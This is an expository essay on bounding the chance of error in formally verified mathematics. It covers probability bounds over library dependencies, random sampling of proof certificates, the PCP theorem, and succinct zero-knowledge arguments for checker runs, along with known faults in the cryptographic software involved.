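Results in a large library may depend on thousands of others, so even a tiny chance of error in each could matter. Suppose a theorem depends on 1,000 stored results, and each has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being false. For any two of them, the chance that at least one is false is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both are false, so it can't be more than the sum. Adding the remaining results one at a time gives

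P(at least one is false) ≤ 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1%.

This holds even if the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 results is false is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about 0.995%. If all 1,000 are false whenever any one of them is, the chance is 0.001%. Correlation lowers the risk here because a single false result is enough to cause trouble. With two checkers it raised the risk, because an invalid proof had to get past both.

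The estimate of 1 in 100,000 needs a basis, and a bug announcement can raise it for many results at once. If it rises to 1 in 1,000, the bound becomes 100%, which is of no use to the overseer. The bound is also useless for very large proofs. Alpöge's proof has 175,187 modules, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of error in each gives a bound of 175%. A bound of 1% would require the chance of error in each module to be about 1 in 17.5 million.

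It often helps to add up causes instead of results. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the kernel accepted anything invalid in the whole library, then kernel faults add at most 0.1% to the total, however many results the library contains. The overseer then adds the chances of altered files, wrong records, errors in the theorem's own proof and statement, and other causes. The total is an upper limit on the chance that some support is missing. The theorem may still be true if one of its dependencies is false, and Johnson's search suggests that it would be in this case.

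### Whether silence is evidence

By 2031 the overseer may find that nobody has reported a problem with Mian and Siddique's theorem. The lack of reports supports the theorem only to the extent that somebody would have found and reported an error. Hundreds of successful automated builds would add almost no support, because none of them would have checked the certificates. Rechecking the certificates in Lean 4.30.0 would guard against damaged files but not against faults in that version of Lean.

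A lack of reported errors is better evidence for a result when its library is actively maintained. If an upgrade breaks a proof, someone has to look at it, and even a proof that still compiles has to pass the new kernel. Mian and Siddique have frozen their certified files so that the files still match the record of what was checked, but this also means that no upgrade will prompt anyone to run the certificates again.

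Chow suggested in another message that the number of errors in published mathematics depends more on how much people care about errors than on what they can prevent. Even without computers, mathematicians could catch more mistakes in journals than they do. He used the term "risk compensation" for the tendency to take less care when one feels protected. If a label such as "machine-checked" makes readers less careful, then five years without a reported error may be weaker evidence for a labelled result than for an ordinary theorem that people teach and use.

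The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prizes only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The wait is useful because the problems are famous and many experts have a reason to look for mistakes. They have much less reason to use 46 hours of processor time rechecking the result on powerful numbers. If even two or three people did so with different checkers, and published the dates and versions, the overseer would have better evidence than the fact that no one has reported a mistake.

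## Re-checking at low cost: samples and short cryptographic proofs

The largest proofs need far more than the 46 hours of processor time behind Mian and Siddique's theorem. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided this way, and a computer can check a suitable division in a second, but the proof that no such division exists for the numbers up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

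Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases, had a SAT solver refute each one, and checked all the refutations in about 16,000 hours of processor time. The checker they name, drat-trim, has no correctness proof. Even compressed, the refutations took up 14 terabytes, which was too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they divided up the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the refutations in about 13,000 hours and then check them. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check, with a formally verified checker, that took 2,608 days of processor time, about four times as long as the original check.

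The proof in *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) is about ten times larger. The problem is to colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on for as long as possible without giving a, b and a + b the same colour. With two colours, the limit is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue (1 + 1 = 2), 4 must be red (2 + 2 = 4) and 3 must be blue (1 + 3 = 4). Then 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. With five colours, the limit is 160. The proof that 161 is impossible has 10,330,615 main parts and fills 2.18 petabytes. A checker verified in the proof assistant ACL2 accepted it after 15.6 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Heule didn't verify the program that turned the problem into clauses, but it is only about a dozen lines long.

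Most readers cannot repeat a check of this size, but they can re-check part of the proof or ask whoever ran the check for evidence that it took place.

### Random samples

Suppose a store holds N certificates, k of them are bad, and someone re-checks m of them at random. A particular bad certificate escapes with probability (N − m)/N. If it does, the next one escapes with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that all k escape is therefore

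(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1),

which is close to (1 − m/N)^k when k is small. The chance of catching at least one is 1 minus this.

If 10 of 10,000 certificates are bad, re-checking 500 at random catches at least one bad certificate with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A 95% chance takes about 2,590 re-checks, because the unchecked fraction has to fall to the tenth root of 0.05, about 0.741. If 100 are bad, about 300 re-checks give the same 95% chance.

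If only one certificate is bad, the chance of catching it is m/N. The 500 re-checks then have a 5% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance takes 9,500 re-checks. This may not matter much if the certificates belong to 10,000 separate results, because an overseer who needs one result is unlikely to need the one with the bad certificate, but it matters a great deal if the certificates are all parts of one proof. Re-checking 1% of Heule's refutation would take about eight weeks of processor time and, if only one part were bad, would have a 1% chance of finding it.

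Where results depend on one another, it helps to start with the ones that support the most others. Suppose one certificate in 10,000 is bad and is equally likely to be any of them. A hundred of them each support 1,000 other results, and the other 9,900 support none. Counting its own result, the bad certificate undermines on average

(100 × 1,001 + 9,900 × 1) / 10,000 = 11 results.

Re-checking 500 certificates at random, and fixing the bad one if it turns up, reduces this average to about 10.5. Re-checking only the hundred important ones reduces it to about 1. Choosing by importance is better for limiting the damage from honest mistakes, but a forger who knew about it would tamper with a certificate outside that hundred. An auditor who worries about forgery should also sample the rest, choosing the sample only after the producer has handed over the certificates.

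### Sampling a proof about matrices

Tomar (2026) used sampling in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*. The school method of multiplying two 3-by-3 matrices takes 27 multiplications, and a method from 1976 takes 23. Tomar proved that 22 are never enough for methods of the same general kind when numbers are treated only as odd or even. The certificates for this proof took up about 13 terabytes in 4,381,024 batches, and Tomar discarded nearly all of them after compiled checkers accepted them.

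Tomar then selected 744 batches and re-ran 382 of them with Lean's interpreter, which is much slower but doesn't use the compiled library. Every result matched. The 382 weren't quite a random sample, because Tomar mostly re-ran the smaller batches to save time. Even if they had been, the matches would give only 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 batch in 130 was bad, so there could still be tens of thousands of bad batches.

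The sample was better suited to catching the fault Tomar had in mind. Lean finds compiled checkers by name, so it could load a library left over from an earlier build. Tomar had tried this with a toy checker and got Lean to accept a proof of False. An outdated library would probably have spoiled many batches at once, so a few hundred re-runs would likely find at least one of them.

In a second version of the proof, Lean's kernel does all the checking. Tomar randomly sampled 9,538 of its parts but couldn't replay 3,258 of them because nobody had kept other parts that they import. None of the rest failed. Tomar partly made up for the gap by fully regenerating 24 larger groups chosen at random, and none of those failed either. An auditor shouldn't count the parts that couldn't be replayed as passes, and anyone who plans to sample a proof later has to keep whatever the sampled parts depend on.

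### The PCP theorem

A sample can easily miss a single error because the error affects only one place. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, from 1992, shows how to rewrite any formal proof so that an error affects nearly all of it. The rewritten proof is somewhat longer, but a reader needs to look at only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The reader always accepts a correctly rewritten proof. If the statement has no proof of the original length, the reader rejects at least half the time, whatever the author wrote. After ten independent tries, the chance of being fooled is below 1 in 1,000.

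The main tool is a fact about polynomials, which are expressions such as t² − 3t + 2. A polynomial whose highest power is t^d equals zero for at most d values of t, unless it is zero everywhere. In a proof with 10,000 steps, each step can be given a number that is 0 if the step is valid and nonzero if it isn't. Exactly one polynomial with powers up to 9,999 takes these values at t = 1, 2, …, 10,000. If every step is valid, this polynomial is zero everywhere. If any step is invalid, it is zero at no more than 9,999 points, so a reader who evaluates it at a random point out of a million misses the error less than 1% of the time. Checking one random step of the original proof would miss a single invalid step 9,999 times out of 10,000. With three random points, the reader misses the error less than one time in a million. The arithmetic must use remainders after division by a large prime to keep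 the numbers small.

A dishonest author could just write down zeros. The author therefore also has to write out the proof in polynomial form, and the reader runs further random tests to check that the values come from suitable polynomials and that the zeros agree with the proof. Most of the difficulty in proving the theorem is in designing these tests.

The theorem alone doesn't solve the storage problem, because the rewritten proof is longer than the original. The reader also has to be sure that the author can't alter the rewritten proof after learning which parts the reader will check.

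### Succinct arguments

Cryptographers solve both problems with hashes. In a simple version, the producer of a result does the following:

1. Run the checker on the certificate, and write out the whole run in a form in which any error would spread.
2. Hash every entry, then hash the hashes in pairs, and continue until one hash is left. Changing any entry would change this final hash.
3. Use the final hash to work out, by a public rule, which entries to reveal.
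4. Publish the final hash, the chosen entries, and the intermediate hashes that connect them to it.

Even with a trillion entries, each revealed entry needs only about 40 intermediate hashes, or 1,280 bytes. The result is a succinct argument, a short file that lets anyone quickly confirm that a stated program accepted a stated input. If the file also hides everything about the input that the producer wants to keep secret, it is a zero-knowledge argument. A company might want this because a proof that outsiders can't reach its payroll server could reveal how its network is arranged.

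Step 3 largely removes Pollack's worry about invented coin tosses, because the final hash decides which entries to reveal. A cheat could still change something and try again. But if each attempt has a 2^−100 chance of getting a false claim through, the chance that any of 2^60 attempts (more than a billion billion) succeeds is at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

### Refutations and Lean proofs in practice

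zkUNSAT is a zero-knowledge system for refutations like the one of the four clauses. As *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) explains, it turns each resolution step into equations between polynomials. Each part of a clause gets a number, and the clause becomes a polynomial that is zero at those numbers. If x gets 1, y gets 2 and "not y" gets 3, then "x or y" becomes (t − 1)(t − 2), "x or not y" becomes (t − 1)(t − 3), and the clause derived from them, x, becomes t − 1. The step is valid because multiplying t − 1 by t − 2 gives the first of these polynomials, and multiplying it by t − 3 gives the second. The verifier can confirm such equations without seeing the clauses in the refutation.

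zkUNSAT needs a lot of memory. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* tested it on 510 refutations of problems from a 2002 solver competition, with a limit of 32 gigabytes. It finished 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290. A modified version, which combines resolution steps in groups of 16 and so stores fewer intermediate clauses, finished 357. One refutation that defeated the original version had about 4.2 million clauses. Heule's solvers added 11 trillion while working on the Schur problem.

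An overseer who arrives later can't use zkUNSAT's results, because the system is interactive and only the verifier who made the random choices has reason to be convinced. Because it is also zero-knowledge, someone with no refutation could write a transcript that looks just like a real one. A newer system, ZK-ProVer, produces an argument that people can store and verify in less time, but in some tests producing it took about ten times as much memory.

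Other researchers have worked on Lean. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024), in *zkPi*, built a system for showing that someone has a Lean proof without revealing it, though it doesn't support all of Lean. In a course project at MIT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, took an easier route to covering the whole language. They ran the Lean kernel nanoda inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). A zkVM runs an ordinary program and produces a succinct argument that it ran correctly. They tried three very easy theorems:

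| Theorem | Direct check | Making the argument | Verifying the argument | Size of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not not not A" implies "not A" | 1.2 ms | 15 minutes | 292 ms | 4.05 KB |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 19 minutes | 274 ms | 4.04 KB |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 16 minutes | 276 ms | 4.05 KB |

For theorems this small, checking the proof directly is more than a hundred times faster. But the argument should stay about the same size for harder theorems, because its last stage always does the same amount of work. Nanoda takes 16 minutes to check Mathlib, so an argument that took a third of a second to verify would save each reader nearly all of that time.

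Somebody would first have to make the short cryptographic proof. In these tests, the stage whose running time grows with the size of the original proof took roughly 10,000 to 46,000 times as long as the direct check. At that rate, one machine would need four to eighteen months for Mathlib. This is a rough guess from three tiny theorems, and several machines could share the work, but a petabyte proof is not feasible for now.

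### A record that is hard to forge

Wang and colleagues' argument comes with a hash of the checker program, a hash of the input and a code for the theorem. An overseer who knows the correct values can confirm that this checker accepted a proof of this theorem. A script that writes "accepted" before the checker has finished couldn't produce such an argument, and neither could someone who forges log entries.

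A succinct argument is only a record of a check. It could correctly confirm that the July version of nanoda accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An overseer could tell from the program's hash that nanoda's bug applies, but would need the certificate to replay the proof in a repaired checker. So producers should also keep the certificate, or publish enough to regenerate it, as Heule and colleagues did.

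As with any record, the overseer also has to assume that the formal system is at least consistent. The argument has no bearing on fidelity.

### Faults in the new software

Someone who relies on a succinct argument still has to trust the checker, and also the cryptographic software. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) warns that a bug in one component of a zkVM can silently invalidate every proof it produces.

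Some known failures came from the program inside the zkVM. In 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had an efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common kind of cryptography, without revealing the circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm used faults in Google's program to forge a proof of a better result. Secrecy made the forgery possible, because other people could have counted the operations in a published circuit with their own software.

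The program that verifies cryptographic proofs can also be faulty. On 5 June 2026, the company Axiom reported a fault in the verifiers for stwo-cairo, a proof system used by the blockchain network Starknet, that let an attacker forge proofs of invalid computations. StarkWare, the developer, fixed the fault. No user lost anything, because only approved parties could submit proofs.

Formal verification helps with such faults, but readers have to know what it covers. In October 2025 SP1's developers announced Lean proofs about 62 of the processor instructions that SP1 imitates. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a fault in how SP1 handles one of these instructions, which makes a program jump to another address. The official specification rounds an odd address down to an even one, but SP1 leaves out this step. The Lean theorem about the instruction is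 correct, but it assumes that the address is already a multiple of 4, so it doesn't apply to odd addresses. A standard set of tests found the fault, which makes SP1 fail to produce an argument rather than produce a false one. Ordinary programs almost never trigger it.

The cryptography may weaken. The final stage that shrinks Wang and colleagues' argument to 4 kilobytes relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Anyone with such a computer could then forge arguments of this kind, and an old argument would be convincing only if the overseer could show that it was made before such a computer existed.

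### Does a tiny chance of error change the belief?

Rabin's test for prime numbers is a simpler example of a method with a known chance of error. Each round uses a randomly chosen number, and if the number being tested isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices reveal this. A number that isn't prime therefore passes 50 rounds with probability at most (1/4)^50 = 2^−100.

Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs while accepting ordinary ones. He challenged them to name a property that matters for knowledge, that every proof they accept has, and that probabilistic proofs lack. Reliability doesn't qualify, because a long published proof is far more likely to contain a mistake than Rabin's test is to fail. The reader's own understanding doesn't qualify either, because mathematicians accept many proofs they haven't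 worked through.

One reply is that the two methods can go wrong in different ways. A proof with a false conclusion must contain a false axiom or an invalid step, but a number that isn't prime can pass 50 rounds of testing even if no one makes a mistake. Many philosophers see a similar difference in lotteries. They deny that a person can know their ticket has lost just because the odds are ten million to one, but accept that the person knows it after reading the winning number in a newspaper, although newspapers probably make mistakes more often than once in ten million times. If they are right, a high probability isn't enough for knowledge, and Fallis's comparison of error rates doesn't settle the matter. Another reply is Easwaran's demand that proofs be transferable.

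The difference raised in the lottery reply is real, but an overseer has little reason to act on it. If a hardware fault has a one in a billion chance of spoiling a direct check, and an argument adds a 2^−100 chance that everything worked and the claim is still false, the hardware fault deserves far more attention.

A more important difference between succinct arguments and formal proofs is that false claims almost certainly have succinct arguments that a verifier would accept, whereas a false statement has no proof in a sound formal system. People rely on nobody being able to find these arguments, which depends on the hash functions and other cryptography being hard to break. Mathematicians have not proved that they are, but they have proved the error rate of Rabin's test, so Fallis's case is stronger for that test than for a succinct argument that a checker accepted a proof. A mathematician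 who accepted a theorem on such an argument alone would be relying on an unproved conjecture about what other people can compute.
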